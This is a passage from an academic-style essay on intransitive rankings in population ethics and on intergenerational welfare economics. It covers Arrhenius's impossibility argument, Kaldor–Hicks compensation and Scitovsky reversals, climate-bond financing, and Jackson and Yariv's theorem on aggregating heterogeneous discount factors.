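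Muñoz treats the person-affecting cycle in the same way. In the colony, we can take each plan's list of levels as its fixed value, and narrow dominance still produces the cycle. So the cycle comes from the gaps in the lists and the rule for comparing them, and we don't have to suppose that Dora's well-being matters more in one comparison than in another. Fixed values guarantee transitivity only if we can also place them on a single scale, as critical-level theories do.

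### Problems that remain without transitivity

If "better than" need not be transitive, the three judgments about A, A+ and Z no longer contradict each other. But if a government has to choose one of the three, whichever it chooses will be worse than another. Arrhenius points out that if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, all three choices are wrong. If we say instead that none of them is right or wrong, we get the absurd result that if we added a fourth option in which everyone's life is terrible, choosing it wouldn't be wrong either.

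Arrhenius also shows that talking only about right and wrong doesn't help. Add a population Z*, in which all 1,010 people are at level 3, and suppose all four populations are available.

1. Everyone is better off in Z* than in Z, and both are perfectly equal, so choosing Z is wrong.
2. Z has the same people as A+, more equality and a higher total. So if choosing Z is wrong, choosing A+ is wrong too.
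3. A+ is better than A for the original ten people and adds others with lives worth living. So if choosing A+ is wrong, choosing A is wrong.
4. Everyone in A has an excellent life, while lives in Z* are barely worth living. So if choosing A is wrong, choosing Z* is wrong.

The argument implies that every option is wrong, yet it also assumes that at least one must be permissible. It doesn't rank the populations as better or worse, and it doesn't assume transitivity. Arrhenius acknowledges that the third step is questionable, but says he can replace it with conditions that are much harder to reject. Accepting cycles therefore lets us describe our judgments, but we still have to abandon one of them or accept that a government can face a choice in which every option is wrong.

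Horta makes a similar complaint about long sequences in which each outcome seems better than the next but the last seems better than the first. Giving up transitivity lets us keep our judgment about each pair, but it doesn't help us choose from the whole sequence.

### Can anyone exploit a cyclic ranking?

A stamp collector with cyclic preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up with the stamp she started with, but a society can't return to an earlier state this way, because each state already includes every change of plan along the way. It also can't undo births, so once the colony has raised Dora, plan w is no longer available.

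However, the colony can change its plans before it implants any embryos. Suppose each change uses up supplies and leaves everyone who eventually lives 0.1 worse off.

| Stage | Plan | Dora | Emil | Fay | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u | 2 | 1 | ∅ | |
| First revision | w | ∅ | 1.9 | 0.9 | Emil |
| Second revision | v | 0.8 | ∅ | 1.8 | Fay |
| Third revision | u | 1.7 | 0.7 | ∅ | Dora |

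According to narrow dominance, each revision is better than the plan before it. But after three revisions, Dora and Emil are each 0.3 worse off than they would have been under the first plan. A series of councils, each comparing the current plan with one proposal, would be enough to cause this, even if no outsider were exploiting the colony.

A council that looked ahead could avoid this waste. Suppose refusing a revision ends the process, and at most three revisions are possible. The council knows it would accept the third, which is better for Dora. Accepting the second would therefore leave Emil with 0.7 instead of the 1.9 he has in plan w, so the council would refuse it. It would accept the first revision, which is better for Emil, and pay only once. If at most two revisions were possible, it would refuse the first, because accepting both would take Dora from 2 to 0.8. In general, the council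 would change to plan w if the maximum number of revisions were odd and keep plan u if it were even, so who will live would depend on something irrelevant.

Incomplete rankings can lead to a similar loss. In Rabinowicz's table, a planner could move from A to C and then from C to D, since neither pair is ranked, and end up with D, which is worse than A. She can avoid this by never choosing a state that is worse than one she has already turned down, though she then has to keep track of her past choices. With a cyclic ranking, the colony could not use this rule to settle on any plan without going against one of its own comparisons.

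### Principles that depend on timing or on the options

The post on money pumps describes a series of trades aimed at people who think that making existing people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral. Starting from a world where Alice never exists, they accept a cent to switch to one where she exists and is slightly happy. Then they pay a dollar to make her very happy. Finally, they accept a cent to return to the world where she never exists, having lost 98 cents overall.

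A reply in the comments lists four person-affecting views that would block one of these trades, provided that all of them take place before Alice is born:

| View | Whose well-being counts | Which trade it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now | The second, because Alice doesn't exist yet |
| Necessitarianism | People who will exist whatever we choose | The second, because Alice's existence depends on our choice |
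| Actualism | People who will in fact exist | The third may be refused, because Alice will then exist |
| Harm minimisation | Anyone who exists and could have been better off | The first, because Alice could have been very happy |

If Alice is born after the first trade, presentists will accept the second. They can't accept the third, because it would require her never to have existed. If they had foreseen this, they would have refused the first trade, since it leads them to spend 99 cents on someone who didn't yet count. One commenter on *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* objects that it is unreasonable for the same trade to become worthwhile just because time has passed, when nobody has learned anything new.

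Horta discusses similar principles that give priority to people in whichever outcome comes first, to people in the actual outcome, or to people whose identity is already settled. These principles can seem to rank A above B and B above A, depending on which is actual. He argues that they don't violate transitivity, because the rankings that seem to conflict are about different things. If being actual is part of an outcome, then A when actual is a different outcome from A when merely possible. Otherwise, we are ranking outcomes together with facts about which one is actual. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin agrees that people might find various person-affecting principles plausible besides the one he focuses on.

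These principles don't help the colony much in choosing a plan. Suppose that leaving out someone who would actually exist counts as the loss of her whole level. If u is the actual plan, Dora and Emil's combined level is 3 under u, 1 under v and 2 under w, so the colony should keep u. But if v or w were the actual plan, the same reasoning would favour keeping that plan. The colony would never cycle through the plans, but before it adopts one, there are no actual people whose levels it can compare.

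On other principles, whether an option is permissible depends on which other options are available. Arrhenius discusses an example of Parfit's in which a woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and both options seem permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability seems wrong. The child's life with the disability is the same in both cases, but in the second case the child has a reason to complain.

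Harm minimisation extends this idea. We measure how far each person who exists in a state falls short of the best level she could have had under the available options, and choose the state with the smallest total shortfall. It gives these results for the mere addition paradox:

| Options | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in A+ | Shortfall in Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 10 | 0 | | A+ |
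| A+ and Z | | 1,000 | 990 | Z |
| A and Z | 0 | | 980 | A |
| All three | 10 | 1,000 | 990 | A |

This approach agrees with all three original judgments when only two populations are available, and it still selects a population when all three are available. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a view of this kind. It also treats different people in different outcomes as counterparts, so Clare's first child can count as worse off than the healthier child she could have had instead.

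The disadvantage is that A+ is the right choice over A until Z becomes possible, and then A is right, although neither A nor A+ has changed. Measuring harm this way also favours small populations. When all eight of Sakamoto's states are available, each person could have had 7, so the total shortfall is 12 in the states with four people and 9 in those with three. Any of the three-person states is then acceptable, so the cycle no longer prevents a choice. But people who never exist have no shortfall. If the colony could also decide to raise nobody, the total would be zero, and harm minimisation would favour an empty colony over all three of its plans, even if every life in them would have been good.

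## Compensation between generations

From here on, we assume that the same people exist in every state. Pareto improvements then can't form a cycle, but they are rare, because most policies leave somebody worse off. A carbon tax, for example, helps people in 2100 but raises heating bills today. Economists have therefore asked whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

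### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Kaldor proposed this test in 1939, and Hicks endorsed it that year. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he thought an economist need only show that everyone else could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was, in his view, a political question.

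*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the compensation test. A policy passes Kaldor's version if transfers in the new state could make everyone at least as well off as they were in the old one. It passes Hicks's version if no transfers in the old state could make everyone at least as well off as they would be under the policy.

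Lozada (2021) points out that a policy can pass Kaldor's compensation test while hurting everyone, because the test doesn't require anyone to actually be compensated. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a loaf and a bottle of milk. A change gives Ann three loaves and no milk, and Ben three bottles and no bread. If both prefer one of each to three of either, the change makes them both worse off. It still passes because they could split the three loaves and three bottles equally, which would leave both better off than before the change.

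### Scitovsky's reversal

The test can also favour a change and then favour undoing it. In this example, the first number is the older generation's well-being and the second is the younger generation's. Each state allows one transfer between them.

| State | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (2, 5) |
| B | (1, 4) | (5, 2) |

Moving from A to B hurts the older generation, but a transfer in B would lead to (5, 2), which is better for both generations than (4, 1), so B passes the test against A. Moving back hurts the younger generation, but a transfer in A would lead to (2, 5), which is better for both than (1, 4), so A also passes the test against B. Economists call this a Scitovsky reversal, after Tibor Scitovsky, who described it in 1941.

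Compensation can make each of two states an improvement on the other when one state has more of one good and less of another. Just and colleagues discuss an example from the legal philosopher Coleman, here with wheat and cotton as the goods. In the first state, a man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. In the second, he has one unit of wheat and she has two of cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two of either. In the second state, she could give him a unit of cotton, which would leave him better off than in the first state and her no worse off. In the first state, he could give her a unit of wheat, which would leave her better off than in the second state and him no worse off.

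Scitovsky's remedy was a double test. B is better than A only if B passes the Kaldor–Hicks test against A and A does not pass it against B. This leaves the two states in the table unranked.

Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the double test still depends too much on how people happen to divide what is available. Suppose the generations in B make the transfer, resulting in (5, 2). The double test ranks this result above A, because nothing available in A is better for both generations. Yet B offers the same possibilities with or without the transfer. Samuelson thought we should call one state better than another only if, however people divide things in the worse state, some division in the better one would make everyone better off.

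The double test also allows longer cycles. In *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* (1955), Gorman showed that it isn't transitive, and three states are enough for a cycle:

| State | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 5) | (6, 2) |
| D | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |
| E | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |

D is better than C by the double test, because (2, 6) is better for both generations than (1, 5), while neither (1, 5) nor (6, 2) is better for both than (3, 3). In the same way, E is better than D because (4, 4) is better for both than (3, 3), and C is better than E because of (6, 2). Checking each pair in both directions rules out cycles of two states but not cycles of three. Samuelson's condition rules out all cycles, but it ranks far fewer policies.

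Just and colleagues think economists worry too much about reversals. If what the economy can produce stays the same, they argue, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. If what it can produce changes, a reversal requires two production frontiers that cross, so that each allows some combination of goods that the other doesn't. New technology usually lets an economy produce at least as much of everything, so the frontiers usually don't cross. They add that governments can adopt most policies to a greater or lesser degree, and that reversals disappear once we consider all the intermediate options together.

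This defence works best for ordinary technical progress. It is weaker for a climate policy that leaves later generations less machinery but cleaner air, because reversals are possible when people get less of one good and more of another. But there is no reversal if the winners actually compensate the losers. Once the generations in B have made their transfer and reached (5, 2), no transfer in A could make them both better off.

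### Can later generations pay earlier ones?

Compensation seems impossible when the people who would benefit are not yet born. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) compares the problem to pollution between two islands. Smog from factories on Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island. If the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back, they can't compensate the Windward Islanders for reducing the smog. Reducing it would then make the Windward Islanders worse off, so no Pareto improvement is possible.

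But if the Windward Islanders also float gifts downwind, they can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation. People alive today can likewise shift investment from conventional capital to windmills and insulation, offsetting the expense by leaving their successors less of other things.

This wouldn't work if people today invested only for their own benefit, because investing less would then make them worse off. Broome and Foley find such selfishness implausible, because most people with wealth leave some of it to their heirs when they could have spent it all on an annuity. Even so, they describe a second method that doesn't depend on gifts.

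Suppose Ann dies before Cara is born, but Ben's life overlaps with both of theirs. Ann's emissions will harm Cara. If Ann cut them, she would lose 2 units of goods and Cara would gain the equivalent of 6 units.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cuts her emissions | −2 | 0 | +6 |
| Ben, when young, pays Ann | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Cara pays Ben when he is old | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

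If the extra unit is enough to make up for Ben's wait, everyone gains. With more people like Ben, a payment can pass back through many generations. State pensions already work this way, since workers support the retired and later receive support themselves. Raising pensions could therefore compensate older people for a carbon price. But Ben must pay decades before Cara does, so he needs to trust that she will pay when her turn comes.

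Broome adds in *Appendix to ‘Efficiency and future generations’* that the size of these transfers limits how much inefficiency there is. If no goods could pass back through overlapping lives, emissions that harm later generations would cause no Pareto inefficiency between generations, however great the harm. Unless Ann cares about what happens after her death, she also has to receive goods she can use while she is alive. A promise of goods in 2100 doesn't compensate her unless she can trade it for goods today.

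Governments can create promises of this kind by issuing debt. Revenue from a carbon price could pay for cuts in other taxes, but Broome and Foley expect that this won't fully compensate everyone alive today, so governments will also have to borrow. It would work as follows:

1. A government sells bonds, and investors buy them instead of financing conventional capital such as roads and ships.
2. The government spends the money on wind farms and insulation, and on compensating people for dearer energy.
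3. Later generations inherit less conventional capital and a cleaner atmosphere.

Only people alive today can lend to a government today, so this is not literally borrowing from the future, as it is sometimes described. When the debt falls due, future taxpayers will repay future bondholders, so the debt itself does not burden future people as a whole. But they will inherit less conventional capital than they otherwise would have.

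Climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, whereas in the bond market about fifty years counts as long-term. A government could keep replacing old bonds with new ones, but lenders would need as much confidence in that arrangement as in a single 250-year bond. Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank, backed by carbon taxes and a share of national tax revenues, that could issue such bonds.

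Broome mentions a more technical limit, which is that convexity is assumed in the proof that a carbon price with suitable transfers can lead to an efficient state that nobody finds worse. Roughly, convexity means that a mixture of two feasible production plans is also feasible, and that people like a mixture of two bundles of goods at least as much as the bundle they like less. Some production processes and preferences are not convex. If these exceptions matter, it is still possible to correct the externality without hurting anyone, but a price and transfers may not be enough to do this. Broome knows of no particular reason to expect this problem with greenhouse gas.

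### How much could every generation gain?

*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) estimates the gain using a 55-period overlapping generations model. The model includes coal, oil and gas, which become more expensive to extract over time, as well as clean energy, new technology and changes in population. The links from emissions to temperature and from temperature to economic damage come from the economist William Nordhaus.

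"Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win" calculates the carbon tax and transfers that give every current and future generation the largest equal percentage gain in welfare, rather than the policy with the highest total welfare. If damages are at the high end of the range, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5 per cent a year, and every generation gains almost 5 per cent. This requires major redistribution between generations, so the result depends on whether payments on that scale are possible.

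Those payments look harder to make in a model with many regions. In *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues find that exactly equal gains would require exceptionally high payments from future generations in some regions. Everyone can still gain at least 4 per cent if every generation in every region pays less than 10 per cent of its consumption. But the carbon tax does far too little to limit climate change unless all the major emitters, especially China, adopt it immediately.

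Other assumptions lead to much smaller gains. Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, model people who live for twelve five-year periods and face uncertainty about climate damage and about how much carbon the economy will emit. The government can share each period's carbon revenue only among people alive in that period. Kübler et al. measure gains by the percentage increase in consumption that would raise welfare by the same amount.

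| Policy | Overall gain | Effect on the earliest generations |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple tax on cumulative emissions | 1.6% | Losses of up to 5% |
| Best simple tax and transfers if no generation may lose | 0.42% | No losses |
| The same, with a more complicated tax | 0.45% | No losses |

Requiring that nobody lose removes about three-quarters of the gain and leads to much lower taxes. We can't attribute the whole difference between 0.42 and almost 5 per cent to the limits on transfers, since the two models also treat climate damage differently. The comparison within the second model is more informative, and suggests that climate policy has to be much more modest when compensation must come from current carbon revenue.

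In all these models, the same people are born in 2100 with or without the tax, so Broome's non-identity objection applies.

### A common unit for people who never meet

To judge a policy by adding up gains and losses, we have to measure them in the same unit. For people alive at the same time, we can use consumption on any date they share. *Intergenerational Welfare Assessments* (Barcons, Dávila and Schaab, 2026) studies economies in which there is no date when everyone is alive. Food in 2030, for example, is worth nothing to someone born in 2100, so we can't express her gain as an amount of it. The paper shows that only units based on perpetual consumption, meaning consumption at all dates, always make comparison possible. Everyone is alive at some date, so everyone values at least part of such a unit.

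With these units, they find that a feasible change to a Pareto-efficient allocation can still produce a Kaldor–Hicks gain. They apply the method to a 1958 model of Samuelson's, in which each person is alive at two dates, and derive a new rationale for social security.

An invented case with only two dates shows how such a gain can arise. Ann is old at date 1 and then dies, Ben lives at both dates, and Cara is born at date 2. At each date there are 10 units of food, which cannot be stored, and the two people alive have 5 units each. Ben values a little extra food equally at both dates. This allocation is efficient. Ann can gain only if Ben eats less at date 1, and he can make up for that only by taking food from Cara at date 2. Cara can gain only if Ben eats less at date 2, and he can make up for that only by taking food from Ann at date 1.

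One unit of perpetual consumption is a unit of food at date 1 and another at date 2. Ann and Cara can each use only one of the two, while Ben can use both. Now suppose Ben gives 0.1 units of food to Ann at date 1 and 0.1 to Cara at date 2:

| | Change in food | Change in perpetual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ben | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Cara | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 0 | +0.1 |

The gain is 0.1, although there is no more food than before. Ben's transfer to Ann, in effect a small pension, produces half of it. But the winners can't compensate Ben and still keep anything. He needs all 0.2 units of food back to be as well off as before, and if Ann and Cara return them, everyone is back where they started. To compensate him in perpetual consumption, Ann would have to hand over food at date 2, when she is dead.

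Definitions of the Kaldor–Hicks test that don't use money avoid this result. Using such definitions, Lozada finds that when people exchange goods but produce nothing, an allocation is Pareto-efficient exactly when no change from it passes Kaldor's test. Ben's gifts would then not count as an improvement.

Economists already knew that adding up money gains could produce a similar cycle. As The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains, Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive both for a move from one efficient allocation of the same goods to another and for the move back. That problem comes from changes in relative prices, so when a transfer is small, the total gain is negligible compared with the amount transferred. But Ben's gifts produce a gain of half the food transferred, however small the gifts are.

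The gain comes from treating a unit of perpetual consumption as equally valuable whoever receives it. Mertens and Rubinchik (2017), in *Discounting and welfare evaluation of policies*, make a similar point about money. They quote Hammond's observation that compensation tests compare people's utilities by treating everyone's extra dollar as equally valuable. They add that the resulting weights are hard to justify when each person can consume at only some dates. In the example, the weights also depend on when we start counting. If we began one date earlier, when Ann was young and valued food as much as she does now, a unit of perpetual consumption would be worth twice as much food to her, and her measured gain would fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

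No feasible payment could turn a Kaldor–Hicks gain of this kind into a gain for everyone, so it is not even a potential Pareto improvement. It may still be a good reason to redistribute, but only if we can defend the weights, as we would have to defend a discount rate.

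## Members who discount the future at different rates

Members of a group can disagree about timing even when they share every benefit. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describes a village that manages its own fishing ground and must agree on how many fish to catch each year. Some villagers are more willing than others to wait for the stock to grow. Even if each villager's preferences are consistent over time, a group that respects the Pareto principle may keep changing its plans.

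### Exponential discounting

Under exponential discounting, each period of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. If δ is a person's discount factor, a utility stream (u₀, u₁, u₂, …) is worth

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

to her. With a factor of 0.9, 100 units are worth 90 if they come next period and 81 if they come in two periods. A higher factor means more patience. Economists often quote a discount rate instead, and a rate of 4 per cent a year corresponds to a factor of about 0.96.

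People who discount this way never change their minds just because time has passed. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers 13.5 units next period to 10 now, and she also prefers 13.5 units in 101 periods to 10 in 100.

Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.5 and Ben has one of 0.9. They share everything and choose the option with the highest total value to the two of them.

| | 10 now | 13.5 next period | 10 next period | 13.5 in two periods |
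|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.5) | 10 | 6.75 | 5 | 3.38 |
| Ben (0.9) | 10 | 12.15 | 9 | 10.94 |
| Total | 20 | 18.9 | 14 | 14.31 |

Ann prefers the 10 units in both choices, and Ben prefers the 13.5. As a pair, they prefer 10 now to 13.5 next period, but they prefer 13.5 in two periods to 10 next period. If they add up their preferences again when the next period arrives, they will take the 10 units they had planned to pass up.

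This happens because Ann's concern for the future fades faster than Ben's. Together they give a unit of benefit a weight of 2 now, 1.4 next period and 1.06 the period after. The first period of delay therefore reduces the weight by 30 per cent and the second by about 24 per cent. In very distant periods, Ann contributes almost nothing to the total weight, so each further period of delay reduces the total by about 10 per cent, as it would for Ben alone. Economists call this pattern present bias.

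Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that any weighted sum of people's utilities is present-biased if the people have the same utility function and at least two with different discount factors have positive weight. If a large population has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weights on successive dates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people who keep putting off saving or exercise. A researcher who treated this population as one average person could therefore conclude that its members are inconsistent when none of them is.

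### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Other ways of combining preferences do no better than adding up utilities. Suppose that a planner ranks shared streams by a smooth utility function and agrees with the members whenever they all prefer one stream to another. Suppose also that her ranking of two streams doesn't change when both are delayed by the same amount, and doesn't depend on what happens at dates when the two are the same. Jackson and Yariv call this last requirement time consistency. They prove that the planner must then use the discount factor of one of the members. If no two members have the same factor, her whole ranking must match that member's. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), equivalently states that every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining utility functions is time-inconsistent.

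The proof goes like this:

1. By an earlier theorem of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, the planner must discount exponentially, with a single factor δ.
2. Suppose that no member has this factor. Take a constant stream and move some utility from the second period to the first and third, adding 1 − γ to the first, subtracting 2/δ from the second and adding 1/δ² to the third.
3. For a member with factor δᵢ, the change is worth (1 − δᵢ/δ)² − γ. The squared term is positive for every member, so if γ is small enough, they all gain.
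4. For the planner, the squared term is zero, so the change is worth −γ. She rejects a change that everyone prefers, which contradicts the Pareto principle.
5. So δ must be some member's factor. A similar argument with five periods shows that if nobody else has that factor, the planner must share that member's utility function too.

For example, a planner might compromise between Ann and Ben by using a factor of 0.7, the average of theirs:

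| Stream | Value to Ann (0.5) | Value to Ben (0.9) | Value to the planner (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 350 | 542 | 438 |
| 247, 60, 300 | 352 | 544 | 436 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the second stream, Ann because it gives her more at the start and Ben because it gives him more at the end. The planner, whose patience lies between theirs, prefers the first because the second gives much less in the middle.

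This conflict requires at least three periods. If there were only two and everyone had the same utility function, the planner could use the average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference. The conflict also disappears if all members have the same discount factor, however much they disagree about what to consume.

"Dictatorial" has an unusual meaning here. In most of social choice theory, a dictator is someone whose preferences decide the outcome regardless of what everyone else prefers. Pakhnin points out that a rule that follows whichever member has the median discount factor would count as dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, even though a different member would decide if people's preferences changed. This makes the theorem sound less alarming and suggests that majority voting might be a solution, since it often leads to the median voter's choice.

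### Voting on shared plans

In this case, though, majority voting can produce a cycle. Three people with discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are choosing among three streams:

| Stream | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 100, 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| B: 2, 65, 50 | 17 | 47 | 86 |
| C: 19, 0, 100 | 23 | 44 | 83 |

The two less patient people vote for A over B, and the two more patient people vote for B over C. C beats A because the least patient person wants the 19 units at the start and the most patient wants the 100 at the end. All three people exist in every stream, so the cycle comes from majority voting rather than from changes in who exists. It doesn't involve the Pareto principle, because no stream is better than another for all three voters. The earlier example of the heirs shows that even near-unanimous votes can form cycles.

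Jackson and Yariv prove that some set of streams will produce a cycle whenever there are at least three voters with the same utility function and no majority of them shares a discount factor. The median voter's favourite plan can also lose a majority vote. Suppose the same three people have 175 units to divide between three periods, and utility in each period is the logarithm of consumption, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The median voter, whose discount factor is 0.5, would choose 100, 50 and 25. The other two prefer 101, 48 and 26, which moves consumption from the middle period to the first and last, as in the proof of the theorem.

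One solution Pakhnin reviews is to let people vote only on one another's favourite plans. The median voter's favourite then wins, because everyone less patient than the median voter prefers it to the favourites of more patient people, and the reverse holds for everyone more patient. This works by keeping most possible plans off the ballot, including 101, 48 and 26.

### What people choose for others

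Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's time preferences. Each of their 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices that determined payoffs for groups of three but never affected the subject's own payoff.

The experimenters set the members' discount factors themselves. They described a stream as a number of blue, red and grey tokens, one colour for each period. A member with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for each blue token, 0.9 cents for each red one and 0.81 cents for each grey one. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the resulting payoffs, as in this pair of choices:

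| Choice | Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 blue | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| | 160 red | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Second | 105 red | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| | 160 grey | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second choice is the first one delayed by one period. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second, as anyone maximising the total would. Across several pairs like this, 75 per cent of subjects were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest reversed in the opposite direction or showed no clear pattern. If everyone had chosen at random, the probability that at least 75 per cent would be present-biased was about 10⁻²⁸.

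These reversals come from how the subjects weighed one member's payoff against another's. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, and the others also gave some weight to equality. The subjects' own impatience can't explain the reversals, because the payoffs on their screens had no dates.

Groups that make decisions for themselves may behave differently. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) had 60 people in Rennes choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones in three sessions four weeks apart. They chose alone and in groups of five, which discussed how they intended to vote and then decided by majority. As individuals, they were impatient and often inconsistent, but the groups were patient and highly consistent.

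This doesn't contradict the theorem. The discussion and voting helped members converge on a decision, and if people come to agree on how long to wait, they no longer have different preferences to combine. Discussion can therefore help a committee, but not generations that never meet.

### Can a planner keep to her plan?

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties. They distinguish three:

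- Time consistency: a plan that is best today will still be best when its later steps come due.
- Time invariance: the planner ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: on any given date, the ranking of two streams stays the same if both are delayed by the same amount.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's requirement amounts to time invariance and stationarity together. A planner who takes both Ann's and Ben's discount factors into account can't have a stationary ranking, so she must also give up either time consistency or time invariance. If she gives up time invariance, she can remain time consistent and keep to her plans.

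To do this, she keeps the weights her original plan gave each person's utility on each date. For the next period, these were 0.5 for Ann and 0.9 for Ben. When that period comes, she compares 10 units now with 13.5 a period later. She still gets totals of 14 and 14.31, so she waits for the 13.5 as planned. A time-invariant planner would start again with equal weights, get totals of 20 and 18.9, and take the 10.

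The consistent planner's choices are the same as if she gave Ben more and more weight over time:

| Periods since the plan began | Ann's share of the weight | Ben's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Millner and Heal give an example suggesting that this is fair to Ann, though it may look unfair. Ada and Bertha, identical twins, inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner would then ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make the twins equal again. A consistent planner would leave Bertha's money alone, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Most people would probably agree with the consistent planner.

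Millner and Heal also question what the token experiment shows. Testing time consistency would require subjects to choose a stream, see the group receive its first payment, and then choose again between what remained. The subjects never did this, so the experiment provides strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether they would have kept to a plan.

### What this means for people born later

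The reply works for the twins because Ada herself enjoyed the money she spent early. It works much less well between generations.

Suppose Ann and Ben are the heads of two families, and each new generation has its parents' discount factor. The families divide each period's output between them, utility is again the logarithm of consumption, and the planner keeps Ann's and Ben's initial weights. The efficient plan then divides consumption as shown in the last table. After ten periods, Ann's descendants get 0.3 per cent of output. Ann accepted this because she wanted more for herself, but her descendants gain nothing from what she consumed. Pakhnin says that in efficient allocations of private goods, everyone but the most patient eventually starves to death. This outcome is hard to accept when the people who starve are not the ones who were impatient.

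Shared resources cause a different problem. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens in each generation care much more about future generations than others do. A planner could make a time-consistent plan by adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, with weights fixed in advance. But to follow the plan, the citizens alive at any time would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter.

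Millner and Heal think each generation is more likely to decide according to its own members' opinions. If opinions are similar in every generation, the country's decisions will be time-invariant but not time-consistent. With Ann's and Ben's discount factors, each generation would use 10 units itself rather than leave 13.5 to the next. It would also want the next generation to leave 13.5 to the one after, but the next generation wouldn't do so.

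The reversals happen without anyone breaking a promise or changing their mind. Keeping to the original weights would prevent them, but it would also give the first generation authority over everyone born later. Millner and Heal use time invariance to describe how generations are likely to behave, and leave open whether they should behave that way.

### Requiring every generation to agree

Another reply is that the planner should consider later generations' preferences from the beginning. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) proposes a weaker Pareto principle, called intergenerational Pareto. It applies only when everyone in the present generation and every later one prefers one stream to another, and the planner must then prefer that stream too.

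In their model, each generation lives for one period. Its members care about consumption in their own period and in all later ones, but not in earlier ones. Children inherit their parents' discount factors and tastes.

The change allows a compromise between Ann and Ben. They both preferred 247, 60, 300 to a constant stream of 200, but their children would not. The children care only about the last two periods, when they would lose 140 units and then gain 100. Those 100 units are worth 50 to Ann's child and 90 to Ben's. Since the children object, a planner with a discount factor of 0.7 can reject 247, 60, 300 in favor of the constant stream.

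To be sure that this planner never overrules a unanimous preference, we have to show that her ranking is a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. With three periods, these weights work:

| Person | Weight | Contribution to period 0 | Contribution to period 1 | Contribution to period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.162 |
| Ann's child | 0.11 | | 0.11 | 0.055 |
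| Ben's child | 0.01 | | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The grandchildren together | 0.064 | | | 0.064 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The totals are 1, 0.7 and 0.7², so the planner discounts exponentially even though it gives everyone weight. Its discount factor stays constant because the children and grandchildren add extra concern for later periods.

Feng and Ke's theorem states how patient the planner must be. Suppose that everyone discounts exponentially, the number of periods is finite and the planner gives every person in every generation some weight. The answer depends on people's tastes:

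- If everyone has the same utility function within a period, the planner satisfies the principle exactly when she is more patient than the least patient person.
- If no one's utility function is a combination of other people's, she satisfies it exactly when she is more patient than the most patient person.

They prove similar results for people who discount in other ways, including present-biased people, by using the discount factor each person applies to the distant future.

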